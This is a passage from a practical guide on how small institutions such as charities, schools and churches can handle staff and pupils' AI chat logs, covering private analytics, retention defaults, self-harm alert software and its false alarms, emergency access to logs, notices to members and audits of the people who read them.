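*Urania* is a Google system that does much the same job as Clio, with this kind of guarantee. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group, and drops groups that look too small. It then picks keywords for each group from a fixed list, again with noise. An AI model writes the summary from those keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model leaves out private details.

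Stronger privacy settings leave the reader with less detail. When Liu and colleagues moved from their weakest setting to their strongest, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The share of topics that matched a version without the guarantee fell from 72% to 8%. In one example, someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and the private summary was about "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

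*Urania* protects each conversation separately, so its protection is weaker for a person who has several. If the bookkeeper has eight conversations about her debt, the limit for her is e^8, or about 3,000, compared with about 2.7 for a single conversation. A system can fix this by adding more noise, but protecting someone with up to five conversations at ε = 1 raises the typical error to about seven, which is half the number of people in the office.

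Google has since used the system on real conversations in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of image requests. Newer methods lose less detail. In *SHIP*, by Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), the analyst lists questions in advance, and the method then releases an invented table with roughly the same patterns as the real data. At ε = 1 on a large public collection of chats, the table gave the right answer to 63% of factual questions, compared with 6% for *Urania*, which isn't meant for such detailed questions. The smallest collection tested with *SHIP* had 10,000 records. The charity's staff would need nearly three years to write that many, and the records would still come from only fourteen people.

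These guarantees cover only what the system publishes, not the underlying logs. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that also processes the data in sealed hardware, so that nobody can inspect individual records. The charity's director has no such hardware, and a private summary protects nobody if the director can also export the conversations.

If one person in twenty raises a topic, a single count at ε = 1 has to cover about 280 people before the typical noise falls to a tenth of the count. One parish is usually too small for that. A diocese could combine the figures from forty parishes, learn that many people are asking about debt, and offer help in every parish without knowing who asked.

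### A default for a small institution

A small institution can set most of the worthwhile limits using ordinary settings and a one-page form. These defaults assume that the institution has already chosen a suitable account owner.

| What to decide | Default | When to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving conversations | Save them for 30 days, or the shortest period the plan allows, including in project folders | The law requires a longer period, or complaints often arrive later |
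| Deletion by members | Allow it, and allow temporary chats | A dispute has begun or seems likely |
| Routine access to text | None | A teacher reviewing a set exercise, or a clinician reading with the patient |
| Access for a case | One account, fixed dates and written search words, with a second person's approval | An emergency |
| Exports | None on a schedule, and delete each one when its case closes | A lawyer asks the institution to keep it |
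| Usage reports | Totals for the whole institution, every three months | An account seems to have been stolen |
| Reports on topics | None for fewer than about 300 people | Several institutions combine their figures |
| Examples for checking the assistant | Excerpts that members choose and edit themselves | Never ask for the original |

The table leaves out pseudonyms and automatic redaction because they give little protection among people who know one another, and because they may make a reader feel freer to browse. An institution that uses an outside reader can replace the name at the top of each excerpt with a pseudonym by hand before sending it. Someone who doesn't read the excerpts should keep the list matching pseudonyms to names.

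These defaults suit the charity well. The usage totals show the director that eleven of fourteen staff used the assistant this quarter, which is enough to decide whether to renew. The bookkeeper's questions about the lump and the debt disappear after a month, or the same evening if she deletes them, though the AI company may keep some of them for a while longer.

A volunteer can set all this up in an afternoon. The trustee who owns the account should then run the purple tractor test, waiting until the retention period has passed before searching for the sentence. If it is still there, the setting is wrong or a copy exists somewhere. The test is worth repeating once a year and after any change of plan.

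## Handling safety alerts and emergencies

If a pupil tells the school's chatbot at bedtime that everyone would be better off without her, the school can't wait for a written request and a second signature before it opens the conversation. Many schools therefore buy software that scans what pupils type and sends a *safety alert*, a notice that someone may be in danger. A person at the school then has to work out what the pupil meant from a few typed words, perhaps in a hurry and without training.

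Most of the evidence on alerts comes from email, documents and web searches, because companies have only recently extended their software to AI chats. GoGuardian (2025) added ChatGPT, Gemini and similar sites to its alert system, Beacon, in the summer of 2025. The marketing can be frightening, and Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) quotes one company's warning that the risks of students using AI "can literally be deadly".

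### Who sees what, from the flag to the pupil

| Step | Who | What they see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software | Every message | Whether to raise an alert |
| Company's check | The software company's reviewers, if it has any | The flagged words, perhaps with some text around them | Whether to pass the alert on, and how urgently |
| School's check | The school's reader | The pupil's name, the flagged words and often the rest of the conversation | Whether the danger seems real |
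| Contact | The reader, or someone the pupil trusts more | Enough to start a conversation | What help the pupil needs |
| Outside help | Parents, a doctor, child protection or the police | The concern, and the pupil's own words only where they matter | What to do next |

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, checked the websites of 14 companies that monitor American pupils and found that only six reported having people who review the software's alerts. But a company's website isn't a reliable guide. They found no review team on the site of Gaggle, one of the best-known companies, yet *Beyond the Classroom*, a law journal article, describes criticism of Gaggle's low-paid contract reviewers, who are expected to review hundreds of incidents an hour. At 200 an hour, a reviewer has 18 seconds for each incident. A school should ask the company who first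 reads its pupils' words and how long they spend on each incident.

Who talks to the pupil matters as much as who reads the alert. The adolescents interviewed by Danzo and colleagues mostly didn't mind a doctor asking about suicide, so a counsellor can usually ask directly and in private. Calling the pupil to the principal's office is a worse way to start. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* cites a 2024 Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which 27% of students without a disability plan, and 33% of those with one, said they had got into trouble for how they responded when staff raised something the software had flagged. These pupils may have done nothing wrong before an adult confronted them.

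If a youth volunteer asks a church's assistant how to get a child alone, the reader should save the conversation, keep the volunteer away from children and call child protection or the police, but shouldn't contact the volunteer. If an alert is about violence at home, nobody should phone the parents until somebody has spoken to the child.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools that checks with the student before it alerts an adult. When a student sends a worrying message, the chatbot asks whether it has understood correctly that they are at risk. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how serious it is, gives a crisis line's number, helps the student write a safety plan, and notifies the school by email and text. If the student says no, one of the company's clinicians reads the chat within 24 hours to check.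 This lets a student who was joking about a maths test clear up the misunderstanding immediately. But a student who wants to hide a plan will also say no, and 24 hours is a long time to leave that student without help.

### Why most alerts can be false

The best figures on AI chats come from Securly, a company that filters and monitors pupils' internet use. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports Securly's analysis of nearly 1.2 million interactions in more than 1,300 American school districts between December 2025 and February 2026. About a fifth broke the districts' rules, mostly because pupils wanted the AI to do their homework. Securly flagged about 2% of all interactions, or more than 24,000, as possible signs of violence, bullying or self-harm. One pupil had asked for help writing an email to tell their mother about suicidal thoughts,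 and another had asked how to commit suicide. In both cases Securly revealed the pupil's identity, and district officials learned of the danger.

Securly flagged only 0.4% of pupils' web searches. The difference may be because pupils tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine, or because the software makes more mistakes with chats. Securly's chief executive said it was too early to tell, since the company has spent years refining its system for searches and has only just started on AI. Klein doesn't report how many of the 24,000 showed real danger. Securly also sells the software, so it benefits if schools find the number alarming.

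Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A school's 200 pupils send its chatbot 10,000 messages a week, and five of these show real danger. The software catches 90% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The share of alerts that are genuine is then

(0.9 × 5) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.02 × 9,995) = 4.5 / 204.4 ≈ 2.2%

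The school gets about 200 false alerts a week, or one for every pupil. It also misses a dangerous message every two weeks.

Suppose a counsellor now checks each alert by reading the message and a few lines around it. She recognises 95% of the real alerts and mistakes 5% of the false ones for real.

| Stage | Messages showing danger | Other messages | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything pupils type in a week | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
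| After the software | 4.5 | 200 | 2.2% |
| After the counsellor's check | 4.3 | 10 | 30% |

At three minutes an alert, the check takes about ten hours a week. Talking to each of the 14 remaining pupils for half an hour takes another seven. Together that is close to half of a full-time job, which a school of 200 may not have the staff for. Without the check, the school would have to spend about 100 hours a week talking to pupils, nearly all of whom were fine. With the check, however, the counsellor will wrongly dismiss a dangerous message about once a month.

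A school choosing between products should ask about false alarms first. If the software caught 99% of the dangerous messages instead of 90%, the share of alerts that are genuine would rise only from 2.2% to 2.4%. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of the other messages instead of 2%, that share would rise to 18%, and the counsellor's check would take little more than an hour. Because stricter settings usually miss more real cases, the school should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

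The result also depends on what counts as danger. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. The remaining share, just over a third, is far better than 2%, but officials could count anything worth following up, not just a threat to someone's life.

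Small schools can get a lot of alerts too. New Franklin School District in Missouri has about 400 pupils and uses a free program called Bark, which has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, according to The Pitch. That's at least 500 per pupil. The district's technology director prioritizes pupils who often set off alerts and relies on knowing them. Small schools are good at knowing their pupils, but nobody can check that many alerts properly.

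### Evidence that alerts prevent harm

In Neosho, also in Missouri, a school counsellor named Tracy Clements reluctantly agreed to try an early version of Beacon. Within weeks it alerted her that a student had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. The Pitch reports that she got the student help.

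School officials in Lawrence also told the Associated Press that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. K-12 Dive reports that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed school staff and health care providers and heard of students at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would have missed. Clements thinks the software found some students earlier, including those who hide their distress well in person, because "kids are more honest with Google".

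Even a false alarm can do some good. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, valued the chance to meet students she hadn't met before, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press investigation republished by Value the Markets. About a tenth of that district's pupils were the subject of an alert in a year.

The strongest statistical evidence comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compared 65 American counties where schools used Beacon over a sustained period with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, even after adjusting for differences in population and region.

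The study cautions against concluding that Beacon caused that difference. A school district that keeps up a suicide-prevention tool for years may well be doing other things for its pupils. Neosho had an average of two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and none in the next four years. That is very unlikely to be luck, but Clements had also built a mental health task force across the town, and she doesn't give the software full credit. GoGuardian (2025) describes the county study with the words "We analyzed", so the company seems to have taken part in it. The study's data also end three years before Beacon began to cover AI chats.

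Companies' own counts of lives saved are much weaker evidence. GoGuardian says in its announcement that Beacon has prevented physical harm to an estimated 18,623 students, but according to a footnote, this is the number of students it sent alerts about. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) counts 1,088 lives saved in a school year, along with 26,855 emergency phone calls and 455,348 less urgent alerts. Even if the count of lives saved is right, that's one life for roughly 440 calls and alerts.

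What happens after an alert is just as uncertain. The RAND researchers pointed out in *Time* that nobody had documented how schools and police respond to alerts, or whether the students get care. *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people*, a review covering schools and family doctors, found significant improvements in four of the 12 studies that measured results, and no effect or mixed results in the other eight. Staff may also not know how to respond. In a British survey cited by *A Self-Harm Awareness Training Module for School Staff*, 52% of school staff had received some training about self-harm, but only 22% rated it adequate.

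Alerts almost certainly save some pupils, but it's much less clear how many. A small school can't find out from its own record, because at roughly the American rate of about ten suicides per 100,000 teenagers a year, a school of 200 would expect one every fifty years.

### When an alert brings the police

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school account. They teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that same morning. Her mother says that they strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to a different school for 20 days and ordered a psychological assessment.

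Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. A careful reader of the previous few messages would probably have seen that it was a joke. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so a second check might not have helped the student. A school should know what state law requires it to report before it turns alerts on, because the law may determine what happens after an alert.

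Alerts about suicide can bring the police too. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those hospitalisations may have saved a child's life, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging.

These aren't isolated cases, according to a Center for Democracy & Technology survey of 1,030 high-school students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents in the summer of 2025. In the resulting report, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), 89% of the teachers said their school monitors students' online activity. At schools that do, between 40% and 50% of students and teachers knew of a student who had got into trouble because of the monitoring, and between 20% and 30% knew of one whom the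 police had contacted. These shares had stayed level or fallen slightly since the year before. They also overstate how often this happens to any one student, since a whole school may hear about a single arrest.

Of the teachers at schools that use monitoring, 29% said the monitoring covers students' personal devices and 39% said it continues outside school hours. A student may wrongly think that her own laptop is private.

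Nine current and former Lawrence students sued their school district in August 2025, arguing that the monitoring violated their rights to free speech and a free press and amounted to an illegal search. Gaggle had flagged one of them, Natasha Torkzaban, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The school had also called in photography students over suspected nudity, which turned out to be a false alarm.

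While the case went on, the district quietly switched from Gaggle to a similar product, ManagedMethods, and argued that the switch should end the lawsuit. The judge rejected that argument in the spring of 2026. She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated and dropped some of the defendants, but let the free speech and search claims against the district continue (The Lawrence Times, *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). In July she ordered the district to pay the students about $113,000 for mishandling their public records requests, not for the monitoring itself (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*). A jury trial is due in January 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). A ruling for the students would mostly affect public schools.

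### Passing on a concern without the transcript

An alert doesn't have to include what the pupil wrote. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it let parents link their account to a teenager's but didn't let them read the conversations. If its software detects possible signs of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the conversation. If the reviewers think the teenager is in acute distress, OpenAI notifies the parents and shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe.

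A small institution can copy this. The reader checks the flagged words and phones the form teacher: "I'm worried about Anna tonight. Please talk to her before she goes home, and don't leave her alone until the counsellor has seen her." The reader doesn't mention that Anna also wrote about her father's drinking and a girl she likes, so Anna can decide how much of that to tell the teacher.

Saying only that something is wrong works less well when the details affect what someone has to do. A paramedic needs to know which tablets Anna has, and a parent may need to know that she mentioned the railway bridge. Without details, a parent may also imagine the worst or demand to see the conversation, which an American public school may eventually have to show them. So the reader should pass on any detail that would change what the other person does, and leave out the rest.

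Leaving the chat text out of alerts also reduces the number of copies. A school may delete chats after 30 days and still have years of alerts, each with the most sensitive lines quoted in an email or a screenshot. When reporters asked Vancouver's school district for records about its monitoring, the district mistakenly gave them almost 3,500 sensitive student documents. Anyone with the link could open them without a password, according to The Independent. A school can keep a short note of who responded and how, and delete the quoted text unless the case is still open or the law requires keeping it.

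### Nights and weekends

Staff who work 40 hours a week are away for more than three-quarters of the week. If an alert arrives at five on Friday afternoon and the counsellor next checks alerts at nine on Monday, the pupil has waited 64 hours. GoGuardian (2019) reported that 80% of the alerts that needed action came during school hours. That was before pupils had chatbots to talk to at night, so the share is probably lower now.

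"Round-the-clock monitoring" may only mean that the software runs at all hours. Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied, 12 monitor pupils around the clock, but only six reported having human reviewers. In 2021, GoGuardian sold round-the-clock human review as an optional extra (GoGuardian, 2021). A school on the basic plan could easily have believed, wrongly, that someone was watching.

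Ten of the companies send alerts to school staff after hours, which helps only if someone answers. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, contact the police themselves when they think it necessary. Some schools also ask the local police to check on a pupil at night. An officer may be the only person who can get there in time, but the visit can also frighten a child who set off a false alarm, for example by writing a short story. The school should agree with the company and the police in advance on who gets called first and second, and when an officer should go.

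A school of 200 probably can't run a night service on its own, because one person on call every night would soon burn out or start to ignore the phone. Several schools could share a rota, or pay for a service with trained reviewers. Otherwise, the school should switch off alerts that nobody will read until morning, or make it very clear when someone reads them. In either case, the chatbot should give a crisis line's number at any hour. There is some evidence that crisis lines help, as callers often have fewer suicidal thoughts immediately afterwards (AJMC, 2026).

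Promising monitoring that nobody does is worse than having no monitoring. A pupil who believes an adult reads the alerts may type "I can't do this any more" as a way of asking for help. If nobody comes, she may conclude that someone read it and didn't care. Her parents may also worry less about a change in her mood because they think the school would have noticed. If she dies, the school will face the same questions as a clinic that left a patient's warning unread.

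### Opening a closed log in an emergency

An alert usually comes with a few lines of text, and often nothing more is needed. *Emergency access* means opening more of a normally closed log in a crisis, with a recorded reason and a later review. It can also begin without a software alert, for example when a parent phones to say that their son hasn't come home.

The institution should use emergency access to logs only if someone's life or safety may be at risk within the next few hours or days, the log might help, and asking the person directly has failed or would take too long. A missing pupil meets this test, but a rumour that a pupil has been sad this term doesn't, because a teacher can ask him tomorrow. If the danger is immediate, someone should call the emergency services first and look at the log while help is on its way.

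Two people should agree before anyone opens the log, but the lack of a second approval shouldn't stop the reader from acting when a life is at risk. The reader phones the second person, then a named substitute if there's no answer. If neither answers within ten minutes, the reader goes ahead alone and tells the second person as soon as possible. Before opening anything, the reader texts the second person the time, the account, the dates to search and the reason. This takes a minute and creates a record that the reader can't quietly rewrite.

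The reader then takes the smallest extract that could answer the question, usually starting with the last few hours of one person's messages and going further back only if they don't help. Some products make this difficult. On Claude Team, the owner can only export everybody's conversations, so the reader has to search the file for one name and delete the rest afterwards. The institution should practise with a spare account to find problems before an emergency, such as a download link that arrives by email or a password that doesn't work.

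Suppose the bookkeeper's husband phones the charity's trustee at ten at night. He says she has left a note and her phone is off. The trustee tells him to call the police and calls them as well, then reaches a second trustee and opens the messages the bookkeeper has sent to the AI since that morning. In one, she asked about the last bus to a village on the coast. The trustee gives the village's name to the police but not to the husband, because a man looking for a wife who has left him could tell the same story.

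The trustee may also have seen something about the debt or the director's hotel bills. Neither has anything to do with finding her, so the trustee doesn't mention them to anyone, including the second trustee. Within a week, someone who took no part in the decision compares the text message with what the trustee opened, and asks whether a phone call would have been enough. The trustee deletes the extract once nobody needs it for her care or an investigation, and the log is closed again before the director asks what happened.

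## Telling members and checking the readers

If the bookkeeper comes home safely, the trustee who opened her messages should tell her that they were opened. She will probably take it better if the charity explained months earlier the circumstances in which a trustee could do this. An institution needs to give members that explanation before anyone reads a log, and it needs a way to notice when a reader opens one without good reason.

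### What a notice has to say

Although the law often requires less, members should learn from the notice who can open their chats, for what reasons, and how long the institution keeps them. They should also learn what deleting a chat does, what counts as an emergency, and where to take a private matter instead.

Suppose the charity's notice reads, "We may monitor use of our IT systems, including AI tools, to ensure compliance with our policies." The bookkeeper, who is about to ask the AI about the lump, can't tell from this whether the director can read her question, or whether deleting it tonight would prevent that.

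European regulators warned against this kind of wording in their advice on GDPR notices, the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017). They want people to know in advance what an organisation will do with their data, so that they aren't surprised later. They ask for concrete language and advise against words like "may", "might" and "often". They give "We may use your personal data for research purposes" as a bad example because it doesn't make clear what research is meant.

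Institutions like "may" because it commits them to nothing, but the word can also be honest. OpenAI uses it when telling people with managed accounts about administrators' access, since it can't know what each administrator will do. The charity knows or can decide what its own administrators will do, so it doesn't have that reason to use the word. Where something is uncertain, the charity can state the condition ("if money goes missing") instead of writing "may".

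Here is a notice for the charity. Two trustees are involved: Amina Shah, who owns the account, and Tom Reed, who has to agree before she opens anything.

> Amina Shah, a trustee, can open your chats with our AI assistant, but the director can't. Amina opens them only to trace leaked personal data, investigate suspected theft or obey a court, and only if a second trustee, Tom Reed, agrees. If someone's life or safety is at risk, she can open them without his agreement. She'll tell you within two weeks of reading a chat, unless that would endanger someone or ruin an investigation. We delete chats after 30 days. If you delete one sooner, we can't open it, but the AI company keeps a copy for a while. It's best to ask private questions on your own phone and account. If you have concerns about the director, you can phone Tom.

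Every sentence in the notice has to be true of the charity's settings. "The director can't" is false if the director can reset Amina's password, and the sentences about deletion are wrong for some plans. The purple tractor test will show whether these statements are true. The charity should also show the draft to two staff members and ask them whether the director could read a question they typed yesterday. If they can't answer, the notice needs rewriting.

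Other institutions need to add a sentence or two. An American public school should tell pupils that their parents can probably ask to see their chats. A clinic should tell patients that nobody reads the chats at night or at weekends, and whom to call at those times. If a church's chatbot imitates the pastor, the notice should say that software writes the answers, and should also say whether the pastor reads them afterwards. The European regulators want organisations to address children directly, in words they understand, even when a parent has consented.

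When the reader or the reasons for reading change, the institution should tell members before the change takes effect. It should apply the new rule only to chats typed after that, because people wrote the earlier ones under the old promise. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, advises employers to ask staff for their views during planning and record the answers, which takes one meeting in an office of fourteen. The EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) reports that 25 data protection authorities are checking during 2026 how well organisations inform people, which gives small organisations in Europe some reason to get this right now.

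### Hospital staff who looked without a reason

The best evidence on readers who break the rules comes from hospitals, where thousands of staff can open patients' records and software can spot those who do so without a reason. The Hospitalist reports that security guards at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital looked at patients' records, which cost the hospital $240,000. The American regulator calls such snooping a recurring issue across health care.

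*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested whether an email could stop staff who had opened patient records without authorization from doing it again. From January to July 2018, monitoring software at a large American academic medical centre caught 444 staff opening the records of patients they weren't treating. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to get an email the same night. It told them that they had been identified as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 got no email, and the centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

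| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper openings | 4 | 326 |
| Further openings of the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The difference is very large, and chance can't explain it. The last row may matter most to a small institution, because in an office of fourteen every log belongs to someone the reader knows. In the unwarned group, 96% of the repeat openings were of a record the same person had already opened improperly. These staff seem to have been following somebody, perhaps a relative, a colleague or an ex, rather than browsing at random.

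Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised, although they write that they selected staff randomly, and the registry entry reproduced in DecenTrialz's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* calls it randomised. The description of the statistics mentions comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs, which must be left over from a different paper. Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* shows that Culbertson is also the chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells software for catching snoopers. Protenus sponsored the trial. None of this is likely to explain a gap between 2% and 40%, but it would be good for another hospital to repeat the result.

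The trial could count only the openings that the software caught. Some of the warned staff may have avoided detection by borrowing a colleague's login or asking a friend to look. Everyone in the trial had already snooped at least once, so it can't show whether the prospect of an email would have stopped them the first time. And 60% of the unwarned staff didn't snoop again during the trial.

A small institution can easily copy the step of questioning the reader. If Tom notices that Amina opened a log without approval, he can write to her that evening, "You opened the bookkeeper's chats at 6.10 and I can't find a case for it. What was it for?" She may have a good answer. Detecting such openings is harder to copy, because the charity has no software to identify which ones are legitimate.

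### A record the reader can't edit

An access log needs to include a reason each time someone opens a conversation. *Towards an information-centric architecture framework for health information logistics* cites a patient-records law that requires logs to include the reason, the reader's organisation and how long the record was open. AI companies' logs can't show why someone opened a conversation, so the reader has to write down the reason before opening it.

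The charity can do this by email. Amina sends Tom her request, and he replies if he agrees. Each keeps a copy that the other can't change. When the case ends, she adds what she read and what came of it. She should keep the reasons short ("danger to life", "missing payment"), because these emails will outlast the chats and shouldn't repeat what was in them.

A reader who wants to snoop won't send the email, so someone has to compare the emails with a record that the reader doesn't control. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, an administrator on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can grant access to the audit log separately from the conversations, so a reviewer can check activity without being able to read them. On Claude Team, Amina could set her mailbox to forward Tom the email that follows each export, but she could also turn the forwarding off, and Tom would have to be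 trusted not to use the download link. Some small plans may have no such record, in which case the charity should tell staff that it can't detect every time someone opens the logs.

*Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017) describes how Denmark identifies suspicious openings of health records. The system uses hospital admissions, payments to family doctors and referrals to specialists to infer who is treating a patient. Auditors also check a random sample of the log. They find a few abuses a year, some serious enough to end in a criminal sentence. At the charity, an approved case can serve as the referral, and any opening without one needs explaining. With three openings a year, the reviewer can check them all instead of a random sample.

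The reviewer shouldn't be the reader or, ideally, the person who approved the reading. People in the Irish focus groups described in *What influences a person's willingness to share health information* thought a visible log would deter neighbours and relatives from looking. One worried about doctors in the family looking up records. Their view that a log would deter people is an opinion, but it fits with what happened when the hospital staff learned that someone had noticed them.

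### Telling members afterwards

Denmark also writes to patients when a doctor who isn't treating them has opened their record. A small institution should tell members every time someone opens their conversation logs, since they have no other way to find out.

A log that members can look up themselves is a weaker substitute, because it helps only those who look at it. *The Record is Our Work Tool!* reports that patients in Uppsala, Sweden, can see a "log list" of every professional who has entered their record. Only half of the portal users whom Benjamins and colleagues interviewed in the Netherlands were well informed about privacy and knew where to find their log. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* reports a survey of 6,157 patients in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden, in which 11% said that someone had seen records they didn't want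 to share with that person. Among the Swedish patients, 31% didn't know whether this had happened to them.

Learning that someone has read their records doesn't always reassure people. Most of the Dutch parents and adolescents valued the list, but it upset one 18-year-old because it reminded her of a meeting where professionals had discussed her without her. A patient quoted in *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* felt uncomfortable after seeing that a health worker other than their dietitian had opened old reports, because the patient couldn't work out why. So whoever reads a member's log should tell the member both that they read it and why, preferably in person.

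Amina might tell the bookkeeper why she opened the messages, what she told the police and what she has since deleted. She should also admit that she saw the question about the hotel bills. The bookkeeper can then decide whether to complain. But the trustees are responsible for the charity's money, and Amina can't forget what she saw. She could suggest that they check everyone's expenses this year, without mentioning the bookkeeper. That would go somewhat beyond her purpose in opening the log. The ICO accepts something similar even for secret monitoring, when it reveals something no employer could reasonably be expected to ignore.

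The same rule should cover people whose conversations turn up in a search by accident. If Amina searches for "hotel" and reads two paragraphs about somebody's honeymoon, that person should hear about it too.

There are only a few good reasons to delay telling a member that someone has read their logs. Telling a youth volunteer that someone has read his questions about children could put a child at risk, and telling a suspected thief could lead them to destroy receipts. Embarrassment and fear of the member's anger aren't good reasons. For secret monitoring of workers, the ICO expects senior managers to authorise it and to believe that telling people would hinder the investigation, and it expects the monitoring to be as short as possible. In a small institution, the person who approved the reading can decide whether to delay, write down why, and review the decision after 30 days.

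### What members want to control

Many people want a say before anyone reads their records. In *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, Hagström, Hägglund and Blease (2025) review research on teenagers' health records, including their own survey of 218 Swedish portal users aged 15 to 19. In the survey, 41% wanted to manage who could see their records, but only 7% reported that someone had opened them without consent, so most of those who wanted control weren't reacting to a known breach. The figures may not hold for teenagers in general, because all the respondents already used the portal and more than three-quarters were girls. Teenagers might also feel more strongly about chats in their own words than about medical records written by a professional, but the survey can't show that.

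People who control access to their records often choose to share them. In Finland, parents can see a child's record only if the child agrees, and 96% of minors agreed, according to data that Hagström and colleagues cite. This should reassure a school that worries about pupils blocking all access, though a pupil with a violent father may well be among the 4% who did not agree.

An institution can give members some say over who reads their logs, though it can't let a suspect veto an investigation. A school with two trained staff could let each pupil choose which of them reads alerts about that pupil. One of the Dutch adolescents, a boy of 17, wanted to see beforehand who was authorised to open his record, rather than find out afterwards who had opened it. A notice that names the reader would give him that information in advance.

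One drawback of openness is that readers may write less when they know members will see it. In an English survey cited by Hagström and colleagues, 72% of family doctors said they were or would be less candid in their notes once patients could read them. Amina may likewise give Tom a blander reason than the real one, so Tom should ask about any reason that seems too bland to justify opening a log.

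### Requests for one's own log

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, members can ask an institution for a copy of the data it holds about them, and it generally has a month to reply. An American charity usually doesn't have to give its staff a copy, but it can offer one anyway. On ChatGPT Business, the bookkeeper has to ask Amina for a copy of her own conversations. Amina should send the file without reading it or asking why the bookkeeper wants it.

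Members may care more about who has read their chats. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data. The European Court of Justice held that he could find out when and why they had looked, but that he had no general right to their names. This limit makes little difference in a small institution, because only one or two people could have read the chats.

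If a reader draws a conclusion from a log, the member should see the passage and have a chance to explain it before anyone acts on the conclusion. A bookkeeper who typed "how do people get away with fake invoices" may have been trying to detect them. The ICO advises employers to let workers see and challenge the results of monitoring.

### Complaints about the head

A complaint about a reader has to go to someone the reader can't overrule. At the charity, that person is Tom, or the outside lawyer if the complaint is about either trustee. At a village school where the head reads the alerts, it could be the chair of governors, and at a church it could be the denomination's regional office. The notice should give this contact's name and phone number, because a member who wants to complain about the director won't ask the director for them. It could also mention the relevant regulator, such as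 the Information Commissioner's Office in the United Kingdom, where workers can complain.

Whoever takes the complaint should save the access log and suspend the reader's access before asking the reader for an explanation. Otherwise, a dishonest reader would have time to remove evidence.

Keeping the complainant's name secret is difficult. If Tom asks the director about only one time the bookkeeper's chats were opened, the director will know who complained. Tom could instead ask about every time chats were opened that year. A regular review helps because questions asked every January don't suggest that anyone has complained.

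The law may do little to protect the bookkeeper from retaliation, so the charity needs its own rule. For a year after a complaint, the director shouldn't be able to dismiss her, cut her hours or write her reference without a trustee's agreement. Before the director hears about the complaint, the trustee should note her current duties and her last appraisal, so that nobody can later invent a history of poor work. The director could still stop inviting her to meetings or give the grant report to somebody else, so a trustee should ask her after three months, and again after six, whether anything has changed.

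### When the workspace owner leaves

The account should pass to a new owner while the old one is still around to help. OpenAI doesn't let the last owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace leave it, so the charity has to make somebody else an owner first. The charity also has reason not to leave the account with someone who has quarrelled with the board, because an owner can cancel the subscription, which may deactivate the whole workspace.

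Once the new owner can sign in, they should remove the old owner's access, change any shared passwords and cancel any keys that let other programs fetch chats. The old owner should delete any downloaded exports and hand over the access log. The charity then puts the new owner's name in the notice and tells the staff.

A sudden death or illness is harder to plan for. A second permanent owner would keep the charity from being locked out, but could also read everything. The charity could instead give its accountant a sealed envelope containing what someone would need to recover the account. The reviewer can check once a year that it is still sealed.

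### A yearly review that takes an hour

A third trustee, or someone from another charity, can do the review without opening any chats. Checking three openings at ten minutes each takes half an hour, which leaves the other half hour for reviewing the usage figures and confirming that the notice is still true.

| What to check | Where to look | What should prompt questions |
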